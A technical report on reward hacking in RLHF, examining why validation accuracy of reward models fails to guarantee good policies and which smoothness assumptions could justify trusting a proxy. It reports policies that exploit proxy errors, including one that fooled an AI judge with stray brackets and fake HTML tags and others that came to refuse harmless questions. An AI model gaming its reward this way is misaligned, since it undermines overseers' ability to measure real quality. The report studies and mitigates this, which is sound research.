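# Structural assumptions that could justify trusting a proxy beyond its validation data

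## What a validation score covers and what it leaves open

A proxy is a quantity that a computer can calculate easily, used in place of something people care about but can judge only slowly, expensively or with error. In language model training, the usual proxy is a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a numerical score in place of a human verdict. Developers compare these scores with a limited set of human judgements, the validation data, and then train a language model to write responses that score higher. This training shifts the language model toward off-distribution responses, which the process behind the validation data would rarely or never produce. On those responses, the score can keep rising while their quality falls. Researchers call this failure reward hacking or overoptimization.

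Anyone who trusts the proxy on those new responses relies on a structural assumption as well as the validation data, usually without saying so. A structural assumption is a claim about the form of the proxy, of the human judgement it stands in for, or of the difference between the two. It limits what can happen on inputs nobody has examined.

### A reward model and its target

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a small, fully specified version of the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model with 410 million parameters, the policy, writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a labeller marks the better response in each pair. A reward model with 70 million parameters learns from the marked pairs, and the policy then goes through 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning to raise the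 reward model's score. A penalty discourages the policy's distribution over responses from moving far from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The labeller is a much larger reward model standing in for humans, so Wolf and colleagues could obtain the "human" verdict on any response, which developers cannot do outside a simulation.

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response. The target $R^*(x,y)$ is the quality that people care about, the proxy $\hat R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and the gap is $\hat R(x,y) - R^*(x,y)$. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the target is an idealization, which expert reviews and independently written tests only approximate.

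Pairwise labels reach the target through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R^*(x,y_1) - R^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 means an even split, and a difference of 2 means the better response wins about 88% of the time. Training replaces $R^*$ with $\hat R$ and adjusts the network's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

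The formula uses only differences between rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that adding any amount $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone therefore gives a reward function that fits the comparisons exactly as well. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, recall that a prompt-only term also leaves the best KL-penalized policy unchanged. That policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\beta \hat R(x,y)}$, where $\beta$ grows as the penalty weakens, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling cancels the factor $e^{\beta C(x)}$ because it is common to every response. So only the part of the gap that varies between responses to the same prompt can do damage.

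The freedom does limit what anyone can learn about the target. If labellers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data contain no information about whether a given poem is better than a given program. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes this limit for reward models generally.

### Two targets with the same labels

The most common validation score is accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the labeller's preferred response higher. Suppose a reward model does as well as possible on this test and also reproduces the target's values exactly on every labelled response. The invented values below are for five summaries of one document, three of them labelled, under two candidate targets.

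| Summary | Labelled | Proxy | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accurate but rambling | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a factual error | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluent, cites invented sources | no | 5 | 5 | −40 |
| Terse list of figures | no | −3 | −3 | 9 |

Both targets predict that labellers will choose the short summary over the rambling one 73% of the time and over the faulty one 88% of the time, so no number of further comparisons among these three summaries could distinguish the targets. A policy that maximizes the proxy will write the fluent summary with invented sources, which scores 3 points higher than the best labelled summary under Target A but 42 points lower under Target B. Under Target B, the policy also passes over the terse list, which was the best response available. Target B's score of −40 for the summary with invented sources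 could be any other number without changing its predictions about the labelled summaries.

The observed labels are equally probable under Target A and Target B, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds between the two. Target B may look contrived, and most people would bet against it, based on a prior belief about human judgement, for example that it does not drop by 40 points between two similar texts. Such a belief, stated precisely, is a structural assumption.

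Something close to this happens with real networks. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size that differed only in their random seeds, combining five seeds for pretraining with five for the later training on labels. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the models with 770 million parameters averaged 69.3% validation accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a starker case, in which policies trained mainly for harmlessness came to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, while a second reward model, kept out of training, penalized them. Because the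 second model is also a proxy, the disagreement shows that at least one of the two is wrong about these refusals, but not which one.

### Low error and high regret

A fair objection to the table is that it treats the unlabelled summaries as wholly outside the data, whereas a language model gives every possible response some positive probability. With enough labels, low average error should therefore force the proxy toward the target everywhere.

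Lukas Fluri and colleagues, in a summary of their 2025 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, worked out when low expected error in a reward model guarantees that optimizing it produces a good policy. They measure the result of optimization by regret, the value lost by following a policy other than the best one, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. They call a data distribution $D$ safe, for an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model whose expected error under $D$ is at most $\epsilon$ (as a fraction of the target's range) meets one condition, which is that any policy optimal for that model has regret below $L$.

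Their positive result supports the objection. If $D$ gives positive probability to every state and action, some $\epsilon > 0$ makes it safe. It is enough that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J}{\operatorname{range} R^*}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward of a policy and $\gamma$ the rate at which future reward loses value. Fluri and colleagues show that this bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt 2$. The trouble lies in the minimum. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses only 20 tokens long, and count each response as one action. There are then about $10^{94}$ responses, the least probable of them has probability at most $10^{-94}$, and the remaining factors are no larger than 1. No one will ever measure a reward model's error to that precision.

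The result turns negative when the tolerance is fixed at a realistic level. If some policy has regret of at least $L$, and the state-action pairs it visits have total probability below $\epsilon$ under $D$, then $D$ is unsafe. The proof uses a reward model that equals the target everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives the maximum reward. Its expected error stays below $\epsilon$ because the pairs are so rare, yet the bad policy is now optimal for it. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Training data will hardly ever include such answers, so a reward model can overrate them with almost no increase in its average error. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies that share no behaviour with one another (a hundred, for a tolerance of 1%), every distribution is unsafe, because none can give all of them enough weight.

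The KL penalty does not restore the guarantee. Fluri and colleagues prove this for RLHF with this penalty when the labelled responses come from the starting policy. Their proof assumes that the starting policy gives every response positive probability, and that every prompt has at least one poor response that is sufficiently improbable. Both conditions are plausible for a language model.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a stylized model to show that optimizing against a judge with low validation error can produce a bad policy. The starting policy writes a bad response once in a thousand times. Good responses are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but an AI judge scores the good ones correctly and gives the bad ones +1. The judge's mean squared error on the starting policy's output is 0.004, which would pass most validation checks. Optimization at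 $\beta = 10$ multiplies the odds of a bad response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the resulting policy writes bad responses 96% of the time.

These are worst-case results. By Fluri and colleagues' definition, a single adversarial reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model, and they describe their findings as weak evidence about current methods. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a reason to expect better in ordinary practice. In a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients, they prove that reward errors confined to responses with low starting probability barely alter the course of training up to a fixed time $T$. The two results are compatible because Fluri and colleagues assume that the policy reaches the optimum, while Shang and colleagues consider training only up to $T$.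 The starting probability that their theorem allows shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows, so rare errors are a danger mainly under heavy optimization.

Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's validation accuracy was at best a weak predictor of how much a language model improved when trained against it. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and measured improvement with a separate reward model that served as the target. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for accuracy measures they had designed to discount harmless errors.

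The theorem of Fluri and colleagues shows that low average error alone does not imply low regret, an inference many people would otherwise make without noticing. The inference is justified only if the bad reward model can be excluded on other grounds. The theorem is a poor predictor of how any particular training run will go.

### Labelling new cases

One response is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect fresh labels on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Wolf and colleagues found that this narrows the gap between proxy and target scores. After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy fell to negative target scores. After four rounds, policies that far from the start kept positive scores. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the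 fourth in every variant they tried.

Labelling more responses moves rows of the table from "no" to "yes". For example, labelling the summary with invented sources rules out target B without any theory of human judgement. But the conclusion covers only the responses that have been labelled, and the next round of optimization again produces responses outside that set. An assumption covers responses that no one will ever label, but it may be false.

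In practice the two can be combined. Dandapanthula and colleagues bound regret by the product of half of $\beta$, the variance of the remaining error on the labelled distribution, and a coverage factor, which is large when optimization could favour responses that the labelled distribution seldom contains. The bound doesn't require the target to be close to the existing judge, but their method for choosing which responses to label does. It samples the responses that optimization might plausibly come to favour, and it identifies them by assuming that the target lies within a set distance of the judge, which they say "typically cannot be verified". The method can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In their stylized model, labelling the starting policy's own output instead takes more labels by a factor of roughly one over the probability of a bad response, or about a thousand times as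 many in the example above.

### What an assumption is about, and whether anyone could check it

A structural assumption can be about the proxy, the target, or the gap between them. The developer has the whole proxy, a network whose weights anyone with access can inspect and compute with, but can observe the target only through labels. Assumptions about the gap, including the premise that the target lies close to the judge, share this limitation because the gap depends on the target. Knowledge of the proxy is therefore not sufficient by itself. In the table, the proxy column is the same under Target A and Target B, so even a complete mechanistic explanation, an account of the computation that the network's weights carry out, would not settle the choice between them without an added claim about what people value.

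They also differ in how far anyone could check them. Econometricians have long faced this problem with missing data, and following Charles Manski they separate refutable assumptions from non-refutable ones. *A general theory of identification* (2020) gives the distinction a formal definition, under which one can tell whether an assumption is refutable before seeing any data. That an outcome lies between 0 and 1 is refutable, because an observation of 1.3 would contradict it. For reward models the scheme needs a further category, since one of the objects is a computer program:

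- An assumption is provable if computation on the network's weights can establish it. Only assumptions about the proxy qualify, and for a large network the computation may be out of reach.
- It is refutable if data can show it to be false but can never show it to be true. A limit on how fast the target changes between similar responses is of this kind: two near-identical summaries with very different verdicts would break it, given enough repeated labels to rule out noise. No set of labels could confirm it, because a target that obeys the limit on every labelled case and violates it somewhere else would have produced the same labels.
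- It is untestable if no available data or computation could count against it. With comparisons only between responses to the same prompt, any claim that the best poem and the best program are equally good is untestable, since the free term $C(x)$ can absorb whatever the truth is.

The claim about poems and programs can't be refuted with the available data, but it could be if labellers compared responses to different prompts. They can make such comparisons, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that doing so improves the quality of labels on average. Causal invariance is the assumption that certain features have the same relation to human judgement in every setting. Whether it can be refuted similarly depends on how many settings someone has sampled.

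An untestable assumption can still strongly affect a conclusion, and the econometric literature treats that as a reason for caution. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) discusses an independence assumption about unobserved quantities that narrows a range of possible answers to a single one, although no data could refute it. A reader who sees only that answer may mistake it for strong evidence, and could make the same mistake with a tight bound on a reward model's regret.

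## Bounding how fast the target can change

A Lipschitz condition is a precise form of the doubt about Target B: it limits how far human judgement can move between two similar responses. Let $z$ stand for an input, meaning a prompt together with a response, and let $d(z,z')$ measure the distance between two inputs. The target satisfies the condition with constant $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

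$$|R^*(z) - R^*(z')| \le L\, d(z,z').$$

The smallest $L$ that works is the target's Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope that the target has anywhere.

### The interval around a labelled response

Suppose raters have given a response the value $v$, and a policy writes a new response at distance $d$ from it. The condition confines the target at the new response to

$$v - Ld \;\le\; R^*(z) \;\le\; v + Ld.$$

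With $v = 0.8$, $L = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, the new response is worth between 0.3 and 1.3, or between 0.3 and 1 if the scale stops at 1. Each further label gives another interval, and the target has to lie in all of them. A second labelled response with value 0.2 at distance 0.3 allows only values from −0.1 to 0.5, which leaves 0.3 to 0.5. The same reasoning disposes of Target B. If the summary with invented sources lies at distance 4 from the short, accurate one, and $L = 1$, its value is between −2 and 6. Target A's value of 5 fits, and Target B's −40 does not. (Where the labels are comparisons, $v$ is a value relative to some reference response to the same prompt.)

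This calculation does not use the proxy. The interval in the first example runs from 0.3 to 1.3 whether the reward model scores the new response at 0.4, 0.9 or 7. This is an advantage under optimization because the interval holds at every input at once, including one that a policy has found because the proxy overrates it. Some methods of safe optimization rely only on intervals of this kind. The drawback is that the guarantee makes no use of the reward model's ability to generalize from its training labels.

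### Slope limits on the gap

For the proxy's accuracy to count, the assumption has to be about the gap. Suppose that the gap changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and that it equals $g$ at some input $z$. Moving a distance $t$ away from $z$ can shrink it by at most $Lt$, so the gap is still at least $g/2$ everywhere within distance $g/(2L)$. Every validation case in that neighbourhood therefore contributes an error of at least $g/2$. If $\epsilon$ is the average absolute gap over the validation distribution, and $Z$ is a random input from that distribution, then

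$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \frac{g}{2}\cdot P\!\left(d(Z,z) \le \frac{g}{2L}\right).$$

If the average error is 0.01, the gap at an input is 0.4 and $L = 1$, the neighbourhood has radius 0.2 and the inequality becomes $0.01 \ge 0.2\,P$, so at most 5% of the validation distribution can lie inside the neighbourhood. Therefore, with the same average error and $L$, if more than 5% of the validation distribution lies within 0.2 of an input, the gap at that input is smaller than 0.4. Fluri and colleagues showed that this step from average error to error at a particular input is invalid without further assumptions.

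The step works only near the data. If the neighbourhood contains no validation data, the probability is zero and the inequality reduces to $0.01 \ge 0$. For an input more than 1 away from all the data, it permits any gap up to 2, which is no restriction on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI judge that overrated rare bad responses has a gap of 0 on good responses and 2 on bad ones. With $L = 1$, the assumption excludes this judge if any bad response is closer than 2 to a good one, and otherwise allows it.

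Limiting the target's slope doesn't limit the gap's slope, because the proxy may be steep even where the target is not. If the target's slope is at most $L_1$ and the proxy's is at most $L_2$, the gap's slope is at most $L_1 + L_2$. Computing a usable $L_2$ for a neural network is a separate problem.

### How many labels it takes

Since the guarantees fade with distance, a developer might try to put a labelled case near every possible input. Suppose that ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each input, and that every input should have a label within 0.1 of it on each of the ten. A labelled point covers a stretch of 0.2 along each coordinate, so each coordinate needs five positions, and the whole cube needs

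$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

labels. If distance means the largest difference on any coordinate and $L = 1$, this effort pins the target down to within 0.1. Halving that tolerance raises the count to ten billion, and keeping it while doubling the number of coordinates raises the count to about 95 trillion. The numerical representations that language models compute for texts typically have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

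The count is pessimistic for a developer who cares only about ordinary texts, since these probably fill only a small part of such a space and the rest could be left unlabelled. But optimization takes a policy out of that small part and into the unlabelled rest.

### Distance between texts

Engineers have natural units for measuring distance when they work on a bridge or a chemical reactor. Texts have no such units, so somebody has to choose a measure, and that choice determines most of what the assumption means.

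The claim that "the reward is Lipschitz" rules nothing out for text unless it specifies a distance measure and a constant. There are finitely many strings up to any given length, and every function on a finite set of strings is Lipschitz if different strings lie at positive distances from one another. Dividing the largest difference in value by the smallest distance gives a constant that works. One natural measure that keeps all strings apart is the distance between the vectors a transformer computes at the last token of each text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, after random initialization and any finite amount of ordinary gradient training, different texts get different vectors with probability one. Even Target B is therefore Lipschitz under this measure.

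Measurements by Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a Lipschitz constant means little by itself. They compared 100,000 texts with one another, about five billion pairs. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair lay 0.620 apart. Any assignment of values between 0 and 1 to those texts therefore has a Lipschitz constant below 1.62, so assuming $L = 1.62$ rules out none of them. In the first layer of the same model, the closest pair lay 0.001 apart, so the constant could be as high as 1,000. In the last layer of Phi-4-mini, the smallest distance was 9.020, so a constant of 0.12 would allow any such assignment.

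Longer texts may have even closer representations. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two sequences that are identical except that one repeats the last token get arbitrarily similar final representations as they grow longer. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues object that standard applications do not meet one of those conditions, which concerns how the model encodes token positions.

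*CB-Orchestrator* (2026), a method for choosing which workflow an AI agent should use on a query, assumes that expected reward is Lipschitz in an embedding space, where each vector is meant to capture a text's meaning, but it does not specify the Lipschitz constant. Without a specified constant, every reward function over a finite set of queries and workflows with distinct embeddings satisfies the assumption. In practice, the method needs the paper's informal version, that similar pairs of query and workflow earn similar rewards.

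Whether embeddings support the informal version has to be tested, and negation is a hard case for them. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. In eight of nine embedding models, the negation was closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and in the ninth the two were equally close. One model gave a cosine similarity of 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has a similar example with a long sentence about research grants. The sentence had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "very well" inserted, and negating one of the two versions raised the similarity to 0.98.

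In the polar bear example, let distance be one minus the cosine similarity, and suppose the original sentence is accurate and worth 1 while its negation is false and worth 0. The target then changes by 1 over a distance of 0.06, so $L$ is at least 16.7. The paraphrase lies at distance 0.18, so the original's label bounds the paraphrase's value only to within plus or minus 3. Using Euclidean distance between normalized embeddings gives plus or minus 1.7. Both intervals cover the whole scale from 0 to 1, so neither rules out any value. One such pair of sentences loosens the bound everywhere, because the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all pairs.

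Cao found many similar cases when repeating the comparison over a standard dataset of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Among the pairs that people had rated most similar, the embeddings placed a sentence closer to its partner than to its negation in 77% of cases. In the next most similar group, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

Measuring distance by the share of tokens that differ, instead of by comparing vectors, creates a different problem. Changing one token in a 500-token program moves it by only 0.002 but can stop it from compiling. A target that is 1 for working code and 0 for broken code therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least 500, so a label for one program places no limit on the target's value for any other. By contrast, Pasten and colleagues prove that for a large class of transformers, an edit that keeps the last token must change more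 than some minimum share of the tokens to change the output by a given amount, however long the text. They also gave language models 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and one with a single wrong token, and asked whether the code would compile. Phi-4 always gave the same answer to both versions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of cases, although larger models within one family did better than smaller ones. An AI judge built on such a model would change little where the target jumps, so the gap between them would jump too.

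For the Lipschitz assumption to be both true and useful, the distance measure would have to place accurate statements far from their negations and working programs far from broken ones. Cao's remedy partly achieves this by giving extra weight to the embedding coordinates that separate negations from paraphrases, but only for tasks in which negation matters. Building such a measure for quality in general requires already knowing a lot about the target.

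### Taking the slope limit from the data

The constant $L$ has so far come from outside. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take the limits from the observed region instead. Let $f$ be the function of interest on a domain $\mathcal X$, and let $\mathcal D$ be the part of the domain in which observations occur. For a chosen order $q$, they assume that $f$ is $q$ times continuously differentiable and that for every direction $u$,

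$$\inf_{\mathcal X} D_u^q f \ge \inf_{\mathcal D} D_u^q f \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{\mathcal X} D_u^q f \le \sup_{\mathcal D} D_u^q f,$$

where $D_u^q f$ is the $q$-th derivative of $f$ in direction $u$. For $q = 1$, this means that in any given direction the function never rises or falls faster outside the observed region than it does somewhere inside it.

The bounds follow from Taylor's theorem. When $q = 1$, a lower bound at a new point is the value at an observed point plus the distance between the two points times the smallest slope seen in that direction. Using the largest slope instead gives an upper bound. Each observed point yields such a pair, and the method keeps the tightest bounds. Suppose that observations cover the interval from 0 to 1, that the slope there varies between 0.2 and 0.5, and that $f(1) = 0.8$. Then $f(2)$ lies between 1.0 and 1.3. A Lipschitz condition with $L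 = 0.5$ would allow anything from 0.3 to 1.3, because it does not use the fact that the function has only risen. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that their bounds contain every function that agrees with the observations and satisfies the assumption, and that no tighter bounds would contain them all if the domain is closed and bounded.

The width of these bounds is also a better warning of prediction error than distance from the data, because moving far in a direction that doesn't affect the function doesn't make predictions worse. In simulations where the function depended on only one coordinate, half of the test points lay outside the observed region. Sorting the points by distance separated that half from the rest but did not show which points in it were safe to predict. Sorting by the width of the bounds identified about 75% of all points as safe before prediction errors rose sharply.

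Pfister and Bühlmann tested the method by predicting trees' foliage mass from their crown area, and abalones' age from their shell measurements. They compared standard 80% prediction intervals with versions widened by their bounds. When they held out data at random, both did well. When they held out a whole range of crown areas or shell lengths, the standard intervals contained the true value too rarely in some splits, while the widened ones kept their coverage and were, if anything, too cautious.

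They describe the condition as "uncheckable", since observations inside $\mathcal D$ have no bearing on slopes outside it. In this report's terms it is refutable, because later observations from outside $\mathcal D$ could show a steeper slope, as those in their held-out ranges could have. Trees and shells are an easy test, because biologists have some reason to expect mass to rise smoothly with size. Texts are also discrete, so slopes make sense only after an embedding maps them to points in a continuous space, and a straight line between two such points may pass through places that correspond to no text.

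### Steering a policy towards flat regions of the proxy

The proposals so far use smoothness to bound the target. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it to change policy training. If the target cannot change quickly, a narrow spike in the proxy must be an error, so training should avoid spikes.

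Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty from the reward that the policy maximizes. The penalty is proportional to the squared length of the gradient of expected proxy reward with respect to the policy's parameters. The argument for it has three steps:

- Penalizing the gradient leads training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the expected proxy reward. Work on supervised learning had already established this.
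- At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy scores. The proof covers policies that output a point in a continuous space with Gaussian noise, and it requires the proxy's own slope to change gradually.
- If the target is Lipschitz, two similar responses with very different proxy scores show that the proxy is wrong about at least one of them. Fewer such pairs therefore mean less error of this kind.

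An inequality makes the last step quantitative. Call a pair of responses sharp if they lie within distance $\delta$ of each other and their proxy scores differ by more than $K$, where $K > L\delta$. The preference loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a reward function assigns to the labeller's actual choice under the Bradley–Terry model. Its excess over the loss of the true target satisfies

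$$\mathcal L(\hat R) - \mathcal L(R^*) \;\ge\; 2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

On a sharp pair, the Lipschitz target keeps the true probability of either choice between $\sigma(-L\delta)$ and $\sigma(L\delta)$, while the proxy predicts a probability above $\sigma(K)$ or below $\sigma(-K)$. The two probabilities therefore differ by at least $\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)$. By Pinsker's inequality, this error raises the proxy's expected log loss on the pair by at least twice the square of the difference.

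For example, let $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $K = 2$, and let 10% of the policy's pairs be sharp. Then $\sigma(2) \approx 0.881$ and $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, so the excess loss is at least $2 \times 0.258^2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.013$. A proxy that treated every comparison as an even split would have a loss of 0.693, so this lower bound is small by comparison. Because the inequality only bounds the excess loss from below, a proxy can still be inaccurate when none of the pairs are sharp.

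The experiments are more impressive than the theorem. In one set, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and, like Wolf and colleagues, used a larger reward model as the target. They kept a KL penalty but reset its reference point to the current policy every 200 steps, without yet penalizing the gradient directly. Within each cycle, once the reward had levelled off, the length of the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the proxy's preference loss fell together. For a model with a billion parameters, the resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% to 78%. Weakening the KL penalty instead did not achieve the same improvement. In a further run with a strong explicit gradient penalty, the preference loss fell below its starting value.

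They then compared the explicit penalty with the usual alternatives on instruction following, measured by the share of responses that beat a reference, and on GSM8K, measured by the share of school math problems answered correctly.

| Task and source of reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
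| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row shows reward hacking. Training against the AI judge with no penalty reduced the share of problems solved from the untrained model's 37.5% to 1.9%. In the runs with the smaller policy, the model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm grew as the hacking began. The instruction-following results deserve somewhat less weight, because the same model, GPT-4.1 Nano, supplied the training preferences and judged the outcome. All the policies were also small by current standards.

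It is much less clear that the Lipschitz assumption explains the results. Gradient regularization doesn't require a distance between texts or a value of $L$, so the experiments never test the assumption directly. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance is hard to define for language models, and suggest that it could be based on the hidden states of the model being trained. They also concede that in mathematics the target could be seen as nonzero only for a single correct answer in a specific format, which would violate continuity. Yet some of the largest gains came in mathematics. Either the relevant distance there depends on the reasoning rather than the wording, or the penalty helps for a reason not given in the proof.

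*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same idea to image generation. It leaves the reward model unchanged but trains the generator on gradients from a flattened version of it, and reports consistent gains on three versions of Stable Diffusion. The evaluation relies mainly on other proxy rewards, along with a limited human study, so it is weaker evidence about the target than the GSM8K results, where the correct answers are known.

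Ackermann and colleagues state that their argument does not rule out regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. Suppose a reward model gives 5 points to every fluent summary with invented sources, whatever its wording or sources. Small changes to the policy leave the score at 5, so the gradient is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect. In such a case, they warn, gradient regularization could itself cause reward hacking, and a developer who monitored the gradient for signs of trouble would be misled. They did not observe this in their experiments. A Lipschitz bound on the target can reveal the error only if a labelled response is close enough that the interval it implies for the target's value excludes 5.

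## Bounding the slope of the reward network itself

The limits $L_1$ for the target and $L_2$ for the proxy together bound the gap's slope. A developer can calculate $L_2$ from the network's weights without any labels. Distance here means distance between the network's input vectors, which in a language model are the token embeddings that the model looks up in a fixed table.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

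The simplest networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so the stretching of the whole network is at most the product of the norms. For three layers with norms 2, 3 and 1.5,

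$$L_2 \le 2 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 9.$$

Two inputs at distance 0.1 therefore get scores that differ by at most 0.9. The calculation is cheap even for large matrices.

The bound is usually far too high, because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose the first matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, while the second matrix multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. The norms are 2 and 3, so the bound is 6. But together the matrices multiply the coordinates by 0.2 and 0.3, so the true slope is at most 0.3.

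*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) estimates how much this misalignment matters. If each matrix stretches strongly in only one direction, and these directions are random, each activation layer between two matrices inflates the bound by a factor of about $\pi$. Five matrices have four such layers between them, so the bound is about 100 times too high. In the three-layer example, 9 would shrink to about 0.9. The paper presents this as the most improvement one could hope for, since the directions in a trained network are not independent.

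### Tighter bounds

Their own method, SeqLip, finds the pattern of active and inactive neurons that best aligns each consecutive pair of matrices, then multiplies the results. With up to about 20 neurons in a layer, a computer can try every pattern. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check. But gradient ascent can stop short of the maximum, so on large layers SeqLip gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed upper bound. They applied their methods to AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, slightly smaller than the reward model in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

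Semidefinite relaxation treats all the layers together. When the input to a ReLU changes by $a$, its output changes by some $b$ between 0 and $a$, so $b(a-b) \ge 0$. The method finds the smallest $L$ for which these inequalities, one per neuron, jointly imply the Lipschitz condition. The problem is convex, so solvers handle it reliably. But its basic form uses a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron, which comes to 90 billion entries for 300,000 neurons.

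The steepest slope can also be computed exactly within a bounded region of inputs. Once the pattern of active neurons is fixed, a ReLU network is linear and its slope is easy to calculate, so the task is to find the steepest pattern that some input in the region produces. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) expresses this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can take exponential time on such programs but are usually much faster, and stopping one early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis considered the method unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers of the time. The region must also be chosen in advance, but a policy under optimization may leave any region that seemed reasonable beforehand.

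### Why attention has no global slope limit

Reward models are usually transformers, for which even the product bound fails because one of the factors is infinite. An attention layer calculates a query, a key and a value for each token. It takes dot products of queries with keys and turns them into weights with the softmax function. Each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens' values.

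Consider three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $a$ and $-a$, each serving as its own query, key and value. The first token weights all three equally, so its output is 0. Nudging that token changes its output at a rate of

$$\frac{2a^2+1}{3},$$

which is 1 for $a=1$, 67 for $a=10$ and 6,667 for $a=100$. No constant covers every $a$.

The slope of attention has no upper limit because attention multiplies queries by keys. The product changes with the query at a rate equal to the key, and keys have no maximum size. The softmax function isn't the cause. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that its slope never exceeds 1/2, and measures values as high as 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2. Many current language models also contain gated layers, whose slope has no upper limit because they multiply two functions of the input.

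Limiting the inputs restores a finite constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives a bound for attention when all inputs lie in a ball of fixed radius. This is a reasonable restriction for a reward model, because its embedding table is finite and most transformers normalize vectors before attention. The bound still rises with the length of the text and the size of the inputs, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes. With a suitable scaling and choice of norm, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves a limit of

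$$\max\big(1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big)$$

for queries $q$, keys $k$ and values $v$. The limit is 1 if all three have norm 1, and 9 if they have norm 3.

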